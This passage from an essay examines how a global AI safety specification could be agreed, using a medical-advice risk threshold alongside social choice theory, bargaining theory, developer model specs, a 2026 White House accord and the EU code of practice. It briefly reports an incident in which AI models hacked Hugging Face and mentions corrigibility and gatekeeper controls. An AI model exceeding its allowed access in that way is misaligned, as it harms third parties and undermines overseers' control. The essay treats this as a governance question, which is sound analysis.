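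The resemblance is weaker in other respects. A specification has many adjustable terms, so the parties can do more than accept or reject it. The organisers can measure some of what people stand to lose, because the world model estimates the harm to each group and they can find out where the doctors are. People in the same group are likely to have similar values, so the organisers can compare one person's statement with the neighbours'. Some people will also accept a small risk because they think it fair. The theorem is therefore most damaging to agreements that rely on compensating the losers. It applies less to a draft that imposes almost nothing on anyone, and because it concerns what happens as the number of parties grows, it does not prevent a dozen organisations from agreeing.

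### How many people should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why a group might choose to do without unanimity. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they ask how many of a group's N members a rational person would want to require to agree before the group can act. Requiring more people to agree makes the group less likely to do something that harms this person, and with a veto the expected harm from others' decisions is zero. But reaching a decision also takes more time and effort. The best rule requires agreement from K of the N members, where K minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort spent deciding.

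Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the required share of votes approaches 100%. Everyone then needs everyone else's consent, so each person can gain by holding out. If 80% is enough, the others can proceed without anyone who asks too much. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where objections from 20% of nearby property owners can block a change to a plot's permitted use. Getting four-fifths of the owners to agree is far easier than getting all of them.

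Relaxing the unanimity requirement slightly can make agreement much more likely. In the earlier calculation, where 1,000 parties each accept with probability 0.99, all of them accept 0.004% of the time, but at least 980 accept more than 99% of the time.

However, 2% of the world's population is 164 million people. In the earlier example, the people with a metabolic disorder, for whom the system's answer was dangerous, made up only 0.1% of those who asked. A 98% rule would let everyone else overrule them. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a collective decision could seriously harm them, as when it changes their property rights, and to accept less agreement for ordinary public services. A limit on the risk of serious harm seems closer to the first kind of decision.

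Their argument also assumes that people choose the decision rule before they know who will be on the winning side. Someone who knows they have the disorder would want a higher K than someone who knows they don't, so the parties may disagree about the rule as much as about δ.

A veto doesn't protect everyone either, because under unanimity whoever prefers the disagreement outcome gets it. *The Rule of Unanimity*, also from the book, points out that when a group fails to take a joint action that would have helped, its members are worse off than if they had taken it. If one veto makes the AI system decline the medical question, people without doctors suffer 28 more cases of serious harm per million than if it had answered.

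### Voting without a veto

Majority voting removes the stubborn objector, but it can fail to produce a decision in another way. Take three versions of the medical-advice rule:

- Separate: the limit is 1 per million for each group, and the system asks users whether they can see a doctor.
- Average: the limit is 1 per million on average across everyone who asks, and the system asks users nothing about their access to a doctor.
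- Higher: the limit is 2 per million for each group, which allows the answer for everyone.

Suppose the voters form three equal blocs. People with doctors want the lowest limit on their own risk, and like Average least because it sets no limit for them as a group. People without doctors fear that under Separate the system will wrongly classify them as having doctors. They prefer Higher to Average because Average would bar the answer for everybody if nearly everyone asking eventually had a doctor. The third bloc, which cares about privacy, dislikes the question about doctors but regards 1 per million as a firm limit.

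| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with doctors | Separate | Higher | Average |
| People without doctors | Higher | Average | Separate |
| People concerned with privacy | Average | Separate | Higher |

Two blocs out of three prefer Separate to Higher, two prefer Higher to Average, and two prefer Average to Separate. Whichever version the voters adopt, a two-thirds majority would rather have one of the others. If they vote on two versions and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

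How often such cycles would occur depends on the voters' preferences. If everyone ranked three options at random, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 9% of the time.

A cleverer voting rule can always name a winner, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every such rule has some drawback. Suppose a finite number of voters each rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

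1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The group's ranking is complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two against each other. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

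The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's preference between any two options becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

Majority voting breaks the second condition because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. WinWin's veto is roughly equivalent to a rule that ranks A above B only when everyone does. Such a rule never produces contradictory rankings, but it also breaks the second condition because it leaves most pairs unranked. It therefore can't determine which version of the medical-advice rule to adopt when people disagree.

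Arrow's theorem rules out any method that meets all four conditions for every possible set of rankings. It does not show that collective choice is impossible or that every vote ends in a cycle. With only two options, majority voting meets all four conditions. The theorem also covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to methods that use comparable measures of how much each person gains or loses. The Nash bargaining solution, which measures each party's gains against what it would get if the negotiation failed, also uses more than rankings.

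Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should draw on this field, social choice theory, when they combine people's judgements. They conclude that a group that only has rankings, and wants to avoid dictators and vetoes, must relax the fourth condition. Many methods then become available, but they give different results. In one example, 23 voters rank three options and produce a cycle. C wins if points are awarded for each position on the ballot, A wins if the option with the fewest first places is repeatedly eliminated, and B wins if the narrowest majority in the cycle is discarded.

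Without the fourth condition, the list of options can also affect the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Drafts of a specification with δ at 1.0 and 1.1 per million could split a majority in the same way. Some voting methods resist this, but Conitzer and colleagues note that the points method, which some standard training procedures use implicitly, is badly vulnerable to it.

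Those procedures come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Pooling everyone's comparisons already combines their preferences, whether or not the developer has thought about how. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury rank each set of responses, then combining the rankings with an openly chosen voting rule before training begins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the work that followed, including proofs that existing alignment methods violate desirable conditions for combining preferences. An open rule would let people with doctors see how the developer had weighed their interests against other people's. The developer would still have to choose the rule, and in a case like the 23 voters that choice decides who wins.

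### How much communication agreement takes

The parties to an agreement also have to exchange information, and Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to prove how much in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). The paper models alignment as a conversation among N agents, human or artificial, about M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in and update them as they exchange messages. They agree when, with high probability, every pair's expected scores are within a tolerance ε of each other on every objective.

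The final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), proves that in the worst case the agents have to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, however clever they are. Suppose there are 100 objectives, as in a typical WinWin negotiation, and ε is 0.01. Ignoring a constant factor that the theorem leaves open, a dozen agents would need about 12 kilobytes, a few pages of text. The world's population would need about 680 gigabytes per person.

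For a broad class of methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually, the bound also grows with D, the number of possible states. If a medical answer depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about the patient, D is about a billion. Nayebi also describes a procedure that always reaches agreement, with a number of messages on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²q²)

where q is the permitted probability of failure. This proves that agreement is possible in principle, but for a thousand agents N⁷ alone is 10²¹. For agents with limited computing power, the time that Nayebi's procedure takes can grow exponentially with D.

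The lower bound means that some sets of objectives and beliefs require this much communication, but typical ones may need far less. The dependence on N² is also less certain than it looks, because the proof in the 2025 version adds up the communication required for each pair of agents separately, without considering that one broadcast could inform many pairs at once. For example, billions of people can read the same published summary without each having to talk to everyone else.

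More importantly, Nayebi's agents disagree only about facts, because they share the same scoring function for each objective but hold different beliefs about the state of the world. Two such agents could argue about how often the medical answer causes serious harm, and exchanging honest messages would bring their estimates together. People with and without access to a doctor could agree on those estimates and still want different rules. The bounds therefore apply more directly to agreement on the world model than on the safety specification. Nayebi presents them as a best case, since the agents are honest and fully rational, and conflicting interests would add to the difficulty.

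### Avoiding the worst cases

Real groups may still reach agreement despite impossibility theorems and worst-case bounds, because they can accept approximate agreement, their preferences have some structure, and they can choose to agree on less.

Approximate agreement is the easiest to arrange, as the difference between 980 and 1,000 acceptances shows. It works well if the remaining objections are mild or scattered. If they come from one group that bears most of the risk, the organisers need another way to protect that group, such as a separate limit on the added risk for anyone with the disorder. The rule would have to include that protection before the vote, because afterwards the majority has no need to offer it.

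Some patterns of preference rule out cycles. Suppose δ is the only open question, and each person has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it. The median ideal then beats every other value in a majority vote. If five people want δ to be 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 10 per million, the group chooses 1, and the person who wanted 10 can't raise the result by asking for 100. Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example with ratings of a model's responses, where an exaggerated score shifts the average but not the median.

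The three versions of the medical-advice rule produced a cycle because they differ both in δ and in whether the limit applies to each group or to the average. The organisers could hold a separate vote on each question. If they first ask whether the limit for each group should be 1 or 2 per million, a majority chooses 1. If they then ask whether to apply that limit to each group or to the average, a majority chooses the average. But two of the three blocs would have preferred a limit of 2 per million for each group, which the voters rejected in the first vote. Voting on one question at a time does produce a specification, but different questions, or the same ones in another order, might have produced a different one.

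Reducing the number of disputed positions also makes conflict less likely. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with randomly assigned, mutually exclusive goals and calculated the chance that two agents picked at random would be in conflict. As they increased the number of agents to 100, this chance levelled off, approaching 50% with two rival goals and 80% with five. The result follows from the arithmetic, but it supports the view that a large population is not necessarily more divided than a small one. This helps less under unanimity, where one person in conflict with the draft can block it, however rare such people are.

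Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values that most people could accept, such as corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. People are much more likely to agree on a short list like this than on everything they care about, and a proof that a system satisfies the list would be valuable. However, disputed terms are the most likely to be missing from it. For example, people with and without doctors could all agree that the system must accept being switched off, but it would still have to answer or decline the next medical question, so somebody would have to choose δ without their agreement.

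## No common client and no contract

In a commissioned software project, the client can settle disputes between the other parties. If a hospital orders an appointment system and its doctors and receptionists disagree about how it should work, the hospital can decide, because it is paying. No organisation is in that position for an AI system used worldwide. Nobody commissioned the system from its developer, and the people with opposing interests in the medical-advice rule have no contract with each other.

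### What a client does

A client does five jobs that accounts of WinWin mostly take for granted:

- It decides who has standing, meaning whose objections the project has to answer. The hospital might invite a patients' group to the negotiation and leave out its software supplier's competitors.
- It pays, so the developer has a reason to build what the negotiation produced.
- It ends the argument, by setting a date and a budget and by choosing when the parties can't.
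- It accepts or rejects the result, after checking the finished system against the specification.
- It can enforce the agreement by withholding payment or going to court.

DARPA, for example, was funding the STARS programme throughout its six months of negotiation and could have withdrawn the money. The parties could veto the text, but they shared a reason not to keep vetoing it indefinitely.

AI developers have clients in a narrower sense. A hospital that buys access to a model can test it first and insist on terms, and a health ministry can keep a model out of its clinics. These buyers have power over their own use of the model. But another hospital may sign different terms for the same model, and someone who asks a public chatbot a medical question has only the terms of service, which the developer wrote. A patient whose doctor consults the system usually has no contract with the developer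 at all.

### Power and stable specifications

The client's power may matter more than the negotiating method. Bergman, King and Lyytinen (2002), in *Large-Scale Requirements Analysis Revisited*, argue that the specification of a large system becomes stable only when somebody exercises organisational power. They define a "principal" as a stakeholder who can make an organisation treat a complaint as a problem and can find the means to solve it. When the principals want different things, writing requirements is a political process of deciding whose goals the system will serve.

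Their main case is Taurus, a share-settlement system that the London Stock Exchange cancelled in 1993 after more than six years. By then the exchange had spent $130 million on it, and securities firms had spent another $600 million. The backers never agreed on whom the system should serve, and they went through about 15 versions of the plan before the exchange's chief executive gained enough power to cut the budget and stop the project.

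Bergman and colleagues conclude that no amount of formalisation will settle a conflict over goals. For the medical-advice rule, a formal specification can state δ exactly, and software can detect that two proposed limits contradict each other. Neither gives people with doctors a reason to accept the limit that people without doctors want.

Principals can also hide a conflict by describing the system's purpose so abstractly that everyone agrees with it. According to Bergman and colleagues, this gives undue influence to the system's designers, because only they work at a concrete enough level to resolve the ambiguities. Other stakeholders find out what they have lost when the system fails to meet their needs. If everyone signed a statement that an AI system must not cause serious harm, the developer's engineers would decide what counts as serious and how much added risk to allow.

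According to Bergman and colleagues, if one principal refuses to compromise, the others can hand the project to that principal, remove its power to interfere, or abandon the project. Disputes over money usually need someone higher in the organisation to decide who wins. Sovereign states have no one above them to do this, and even a single government can find it difficult to settle such disputes. The US armed services all answered to the same president, but Bergman and colleagues suggest that the military's worldwide command-and-control system, a multi-billion-dollar project of the 1970s and early 1980s, failed because the services were reluctant to subordinate their own command authority to it.

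One failed project and a theoretical model are not enough to show that *only* power stabilises a large specification, and Bergman and colleagues themselves ask for more empirical research. The internet's technical standards are a counterexample. Engineers from competing companies write them in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no client, works by "rough consensus" and cannot make anybody use the results. Manufacturers adopt the standards anyway, because a device that doesn't follow them cannot connect to the others.

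Engineers who disagree about a protocol would generally rather accept either version than have two incompatible ones. That incentive to agree is missing for much of an AI safety specification. A chatbot with a δ of 5 per million works just as well when a competitor's limit is 1 per million, and people with and without access to a doctor care a great deal which limit is chosen.

### Software sold to a market

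Packaged software is a closer precedent for a widely available AI model than commissioned software is. The customer for a commissioned system is known in advance, and the specification often serves as the contract. A vendor of packaged software sells the same program to thousands of customers, none of whom commissioned it. The vendor continuously collects requests, ranks them, estimates what each would cost and picks some for the next release. Engineers call this market-driven development, and Sony Ericsson developed its phones this way.

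For *Requirements Engineering Challenges in Market-Driven Software Development*, Karlsson, Dahlstedt and colleagues (2007) interviewed fourteen employees at eight software companies and held a focus group with practitioners. They found difficulties including a constant flow of new requirements, release plans based on uncertain estimates, and poor communication between marketing staff and developers. These difficulties make it hard for a vendor to choose requirements well, but the vendor does not need its customers to agree with each other, so it has no equivalent of the WinWin equilibrium to reach.

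| Job | Commissioned system | Packaged software | AI model available worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whose objections count | Client | Vendor | Developer |
| Pay | Client | Customers, mostly after release | Investors, subscribers and business customers |
| End the argument | Client | Vendor | Developer |
| Accept or reject the result | Client, against the specification | Each customer, by buying or not | Each customer, by using it or not |
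| Enforce promises | Client, under the contract | Customers, under the licence and consumer law | Customers, under the developer's terms; courts and regulators in some countries |

Competition gives customers some protection even without negotiation. An office that dislikes one word processor can buy another, so vendors listen to customers to avoid losing sales. AI developers compete hard too, and a model that refused every medical question would lose users.

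However, a market gives the most weight to the people who spend the most. People without access to a doctor are likely to be among the poorer users of a medical AI system, so a developer could serve its paying customers well and still choose the wrong rule for these users. A patient whose doctor uses the system cannot switch to another product, and may not know which one the doctor has. Customers also struggle to choose the safer of two products when the difference is one case of serious harm per million, because hardly any of them will ever notice it.

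### What each side gets if talks fail

A client also affects the bargaining before anyone reaches an agreement, because a developer without a buyer has little to gain from walking away. The bargaining solutions that ARIA wants for safety specifications make this effect easy to calculate. The best known comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950. For two parties A and B, it selects the feasible agreement that maximises

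(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the values of the agreement to the two parties, and d_A and d_B are the values of the disagreement outcome. Neither party accepts less than it would get without a deal.

Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: no other agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other, parties in identical positions get the same, the units each party uses to measure value don't matter, and removing options the rule did not select doesn't change the result.

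Suppose A is a developer, B represents the people its system affects, and they have 10 units of benefit to divide. If A gets x, B gets 10 − x. When failing to agree leaves both with nothing, the product of their gains is x(10 − x). This is largest at x = 5, so each side gets 5.

If A can release the system without B's agreement and keep 6, the product becomes (x − 6)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 8. A gets 8 and B gets 2. The rule treats them equally in that both gain 2 compared with having no deal, but A starts from a much better position. In general, A's share is (10 + d_A − d_B)/2, so each extra unit that A could secure alone adds half a unit to its share.

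| If talks fail, A gets | If talks fail, B gets | A's share of a deal | B's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | 9 | 1 |

In the last row, an unregulated release would harm B, so B accepts an even smaller share to avoid it. The second row could describe a developer that expects lawsuits or fines to cost it half of what it would gain by releasing alone. The prospect of such penalties improves B's position even if the parties reach a deal and no court ever imposes them.

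Unlike A, real developers may care about patients or fear for their reputations, and either concern makes a release without agreement less attractive. Nash's solution also assumes that the parties will keep any bargain they make, which brings back the problem of enforcement.

The medical-advice rule shows how much depends on the disagreement outcome. If the AI system declines to answer until everyone agrees, people without doctors suffer 40 cases of serious harm per million instead of 12, so they would make large concessions for any rule that lets it answer. People with doctors suffer 10, the lowest figure available to them, so they can wait.

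If the system instead answers everybody until there is an agreement, both groups suffer 12 cases per million. People without doctors already have what they wanted, while people with doctors need a deal to bring their rate back to 10. Changing what the system does before an agreement moves the bargaining advantage from one group to the other, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Nash's formula can't determine which of these starting points is right, because the disagreement outcome is one of its inputs. A government or a client could set that outcome, for example by prohibiting medical answers until a rule is in place. Without either, it is whatever the developer's released system already does.

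### Contracts that leave things out

Even if the parties agreed on a text, they would still face situations they had not foreseen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function that a developer gives an AI system to the incomplete contracts studied in law and economics. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every contingency, and human contracts usually are, perhaps necessarily. A reward function similarly leaves out some of what the designer, the users and other affected people value, and the system may do badly on whatever is missing.

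Incomplete contracts work reasonably well between people because institutions and shared norms outside the contract fill in the gaps. Suppose a clinic's contract requires a pharmacist to fill every prescription within an hour, and one prescription contains an obvious tenfold overdose. The pharmacist phones the doctor, even if that takes two hours, because the profession expects it. A court would be unlikely to excuse a pharmacist who handed over the drug and cited the deadline. Judges can interpret an ambiguous term, supply a missing one, refuse to enforce an outrageous one, and order someone to pay for the damage.

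A safety specification for the whole world has much less of this support. Suppose the medical-advice rule defines serious harm as death or hospital admission within 30 days. If a drug destroyed a patient's kidneys over two years, the damage would not count, and the verifier would correctly report that the system met its specification. The people who agreed to the rule would say they hadn't meant this, but no court has worldwide authority to decide what they did mean, and judges in different countries could reach opposite conclusions. Norms also vary. Doctors in some countries tell a dying patient the prognosis, while in others they tell the family first, so "what any sensible doctor would do" doesn't always identify one answer.

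Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could interpret an incomplete objective in light of the surrounding norms, as people do with contracts. This looks more feasible than it did in 2018, since language models can now describe professional norms in detail and often identify when an instruction has an absurd consequence. But a model's good judgement is a poor substitute for a clause missing from a design with mathematical guarantees, because relying on that judgement requires trust that the proof was meant to make unnecessary.

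A system that filled the gaps would also need a way to choose whose norms to use. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes misalignment caused by badly specified objectives or missing information from misalignment caused by conflicts among the people a system is supposed to serve. A system could have a precise objective and be fully transparent, and still benefit one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that better engineering alone can't solve this second kind, and that institutions have to manage it continually, with some way for affected communities to contest decisions.

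LaCroix also points to a limit on what courts can do, which economists call non-verifiability. The parties may see what happened but be unable to prove it to an outsider. This problem is acute for the medical-advice rule. Among people with doctors, 12 per million suffer serious harm if the system answers, and 10 would have suffered it anyway. None of the 12 can show that they are one of the extra two. A regulator with data on millions of patients might detect that the developer had exceeded δ, but an individual patient could almost never win damages.

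### The rules developers write for themselves

For now, the companies that train the leading models write the main documents about how those models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026.

Both documents specify who has standing to instruct the model. The Model Spec's chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives the most trust to Anthropic, then generally to business customers, then to users. It tells the model to consider other people's interests, but those people cannot give the model instructions.

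Each company can amend its own document. Both have asked the public for suggestions, but no outside party can vote on the text or block a change. Publication still has some value because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

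In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a common set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The chief executives of Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

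The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
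- By the same date, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The White House has done part of a client's work by bringing the companies together and getting them to commit to dates. But each company hires its own auditor, and its own board reviews the result. The commitments remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

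The wording also leaves the companies a lot to decide. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the aim of ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Under the accord, the company will initially determine which ways are expected. This may be reasonable for a first agreement among competitors, since defining every term would probably have taken much longer. The accord also refers to possible future "laws or regulations", so a stricter federal regime could follow. It contains no threshold like δ, and no representatives of the people who would bear the risk signed it.

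Courts put some outside pressure on developers. Duball describes a California class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. In the bargaining example, such claims reduce what a developer can expect to keep by releasing a system alone. But they generally come after the harm, and each court applies the law of its own country.

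### What governments have agreed

Governments could in principle act together as a client for the world. The United States has rejected that role for international bodies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government opposed centralised control and global governance of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the plan's 103 recommendations were in varying states of progress by late August 2026.

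China has taken the opposite public position. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported a role for the United Nations, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. But governments can support an international organisation much more easily than they can accept its decisions about their own companies, and neither proposal settled how such a body could overrule a member state.

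In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. They could help countries agree on a world model, for instance on how often AI medical answers cause serious harm, but the panel has no authority to choose δ.

ARIA's change of strategy suggests that a binding arrangement is far off. The agency had hoped for a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's actions against a verified specification. By May 2026, Ammann thought this consensus less likely to form in time, and the Safeguarded AI programme had turned to helping society withstand AI-related dangers, starting with cybersecurity. This is one programme director's assessment, not a systematic forecast, but ARIA had based part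 of its strategy on the consensus. Ammann adds that a proof's value depends on which parties are willing to act on it. A regulator that distrusts the developer's specification has no reason to accept a proof that the system meets it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has come closest to being a client with many parties. Its AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

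The process was large for a requirements negotiation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes nearly 1,000 stakeholders, as well as representatives of EU member states and observers from Europe and elsewhere. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 13 independent experts wrote the text, and the number of stakeholders eventually passed 1,000. The experts took about nine months, only three months longer than the STARS organisations needed for their shared vision.

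They could work that fast because they did not need everyone's consent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, appointed the experts to chair four working groups. For the first draft, in November 2024, the experts used the responses to a consultation and a workshop for model providers, as the European Commission explains. The working groups then discussed the draft over four days, before a plenary meeting. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs gave participants until 30 March to comment through an online survey. Participants could criticise a clause in each round but, unlike stakeholders in WinWin, could not keep an issue open.

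The final text appeared on 10 July 2025. Public authorities made the final decision. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, confirmed that the code was adequate as a voluntary way of demonstrating compliance. The experts could not keep drafting until everybody was satisfied, because the law made the providers' obligations take effect on 2 August 2025.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a later count of 24 signatories, including Anthropic, with Meta still publicly opposed.

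Meta's refusal did much less damage than a veto would have done in WinWin. The code took effect for the others, and Meta still has to comply with the AI Act by some other means. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the drafting failed, and it provides for fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that left the negotiations would therefore still have been bound by law, which is the main difference between this process and the White House accord.

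The IAPP reports that industry groups found the drafts too restrictive, while civil society organisations and safety advocates thought the experts deferred too much to technology companies. These opposing complaints don't show that the result was balanced, because each side would have had reason to press for more whatever the draft contained. *Regulating AI Agents* records a more specific criticism, that several leading US providers had privileged access near the end and gained disproportionate influence over the final text.

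The providers' strong position has a legal basis. The Act lets the AI Office invite them to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support" the process. There is also a practical argument, since providers know how their models work and have to carry out the measures, and a voluntary code that none of them signed would achieve little. This justifies consulting them closely, but it is a weaker defence of giving them access that others did not have, because the people a rule protects may know things about its effects that a provider does not.

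*Regulating AI Agents* observes that providers have also kept considerable discretion over how to comply. Under the safety and security chapter, a company must set and justify its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so the code can require a threshold without fixing its value. The chapter concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so the added risk from ordinary medical answers would probably fall outside it.

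Since adoption, the signatories have set up a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to apply the code consistently. Most AI behaviour documents lack a standing forum like this, chaired by a public authority, where questions of interpretation can come up. The companies have a place on the taskforce because they signed the code, but the patients, doctors and charities affected by their models had no opportunity to sign.

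The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, roughly one in 18 of the world's people. Providers may follow the code elsewhere because one set of procedures is cheaper to run than several, and people outside the EU could then benefit. But if a provider applies weaker safeguards outside the EU, people there cannot ask the Commission to enforce the code on their behalf.

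## People who cannot take part, including those not yet born

Patients outside the EU have little power over an AI developer, but they can complain, unlike a two-year-old or someone who will be born in 2060. About 130 million people are born each year, so a specification that stays in force for ten years will apply to more than a billion people born after the parties accepted it.

### Why silence looks like consent

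Absent people don't enter win conditions or raise issues, so an agreement that harms only them passes WinWin's test for a finished negotiation. The test can even encourage such agreements, because parties who are stuck can sometimes settle by shifting a burden onto someone absent.

Suppose an AI system recommends antibiotics freely. Patients with and without access to a doctor recover faster, so both groups are content. But bacteria gradually become resistant, and decades later people die of infections that the drugs would once have cured. The system's recommendations still satisfy the medical-advice rule, because the rule covers only harm to the person who asks.

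How much a missing objection matters depends on why the person is absent:

| Who is absent | Can anyone find out what they want? | When can they object? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults whom nobody invited | Yes, by asking them | As soon as they hear of the agreement |
| Young children | Partly, by observing and asking | When they are older |
| Animals | Partly, by observing | Never |
| People not yet born | No | After the agreement has shaped the world they live in |

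Adults who were left out can still raise an issue, which is how the method is supposed to work. Young children and animals cannot, though a doctor can measure what a dose does to a toddler and a vet can usually tell when an animal is in pain. Nobody can ask or observe people not yet born, and the no-objection test cannot detect when an agreement is bad for them.

### Proxies in requirements engineering

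When a stakeholder cannot take part, engineers usually appoint a proxy. In the USC library projects, for example, students entered the librarians' win conditions. Even the maintainers whom Boehm and colleagues wanted to include may need a proxy, because the client may not have hired them yet.

Value sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout a system's development, helps engineers notice who has been left out. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects in other ways. For example, designers of computerised medical records often considered hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

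Sometimes engineers can ask indirect stakeholders themselves. One research team tested large screens that gave office workers a live view of the plaza outside. The camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, so the researchers surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, a difference that a single proxy for "passers-by" could easily have missed.

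Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that for some designs every human being may be an indirect stakeholder. They suggest prioritizing people whom the system affects strongly and large groups that it affects somewhat. If children or elderly people have limited cognitive competence, members of their own group should represent them where possible, and advocates where not. This is sensible advice, but the designers have to judge who is strongly affected before hearing from those people. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, make the related criticism that designers typically interpret what stakeholders value in value sensitive design.

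Engineers who work on sustainability need proxies more than most, because many of the people they are concerned about do not exist yet. *Rethinking Sustainability Requirements* (2021) includes future generations, animals and ecosystems among the "silent stakeholders" that a design may overlook. *The Karlskrona Manifesto for Sustainability Design* (Becker, Chitchyan et al., 2015), which researchers began at a 2014 conference in Karlskrona, Sweden, criticises projects for treating the far future as almost worthless and for measuring success on the day the project ends. Its thirteen signatories wanted consensus among themselves, but *Sustainability Design and Software* (Becker, Chitchyan et al., 2015) describes universal consensus as elusive and perhaps undesirable.

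*Requirements* (Becker, Betz and colleagues, 2016) describes two versions of a project to build a purchasing system for an energy company, to show what such a commitment would change. In the ordinary version, the project leader concentrates on stakeholders who can "stop the show", much as Theory W concentrates on those who are critical to success. In the other version, the team looks for the people the system will affect most, inside or outside the company. A sustainability expert acts as a "surrogate stakeholder" for the wider community and the environment, which keeps the number of participants manageable, and the team tracks the results for 36 months after completion. Only the ordinary version reflects how such projects usually go, so the comparison is not evidence that the expert would have improved the result.

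Appointing an advocate still makes practical sense. Penzenstadler, Femmer and Richardson (2013), in *Who is the advocate?*, argue that an objective with no stakeholder will get too little attention and eventually disappear. They propose looking for advocates by going through the dimensions of sustainability, adapting a standard list, working up from an organisation chart, or examining the project's activities. Penzenstadler (2025), in *Growing Deeper Roots*, finds that developers still ignore non-human stakeholders, and offers a taxonomy to help them treat nature as a stakeholder.

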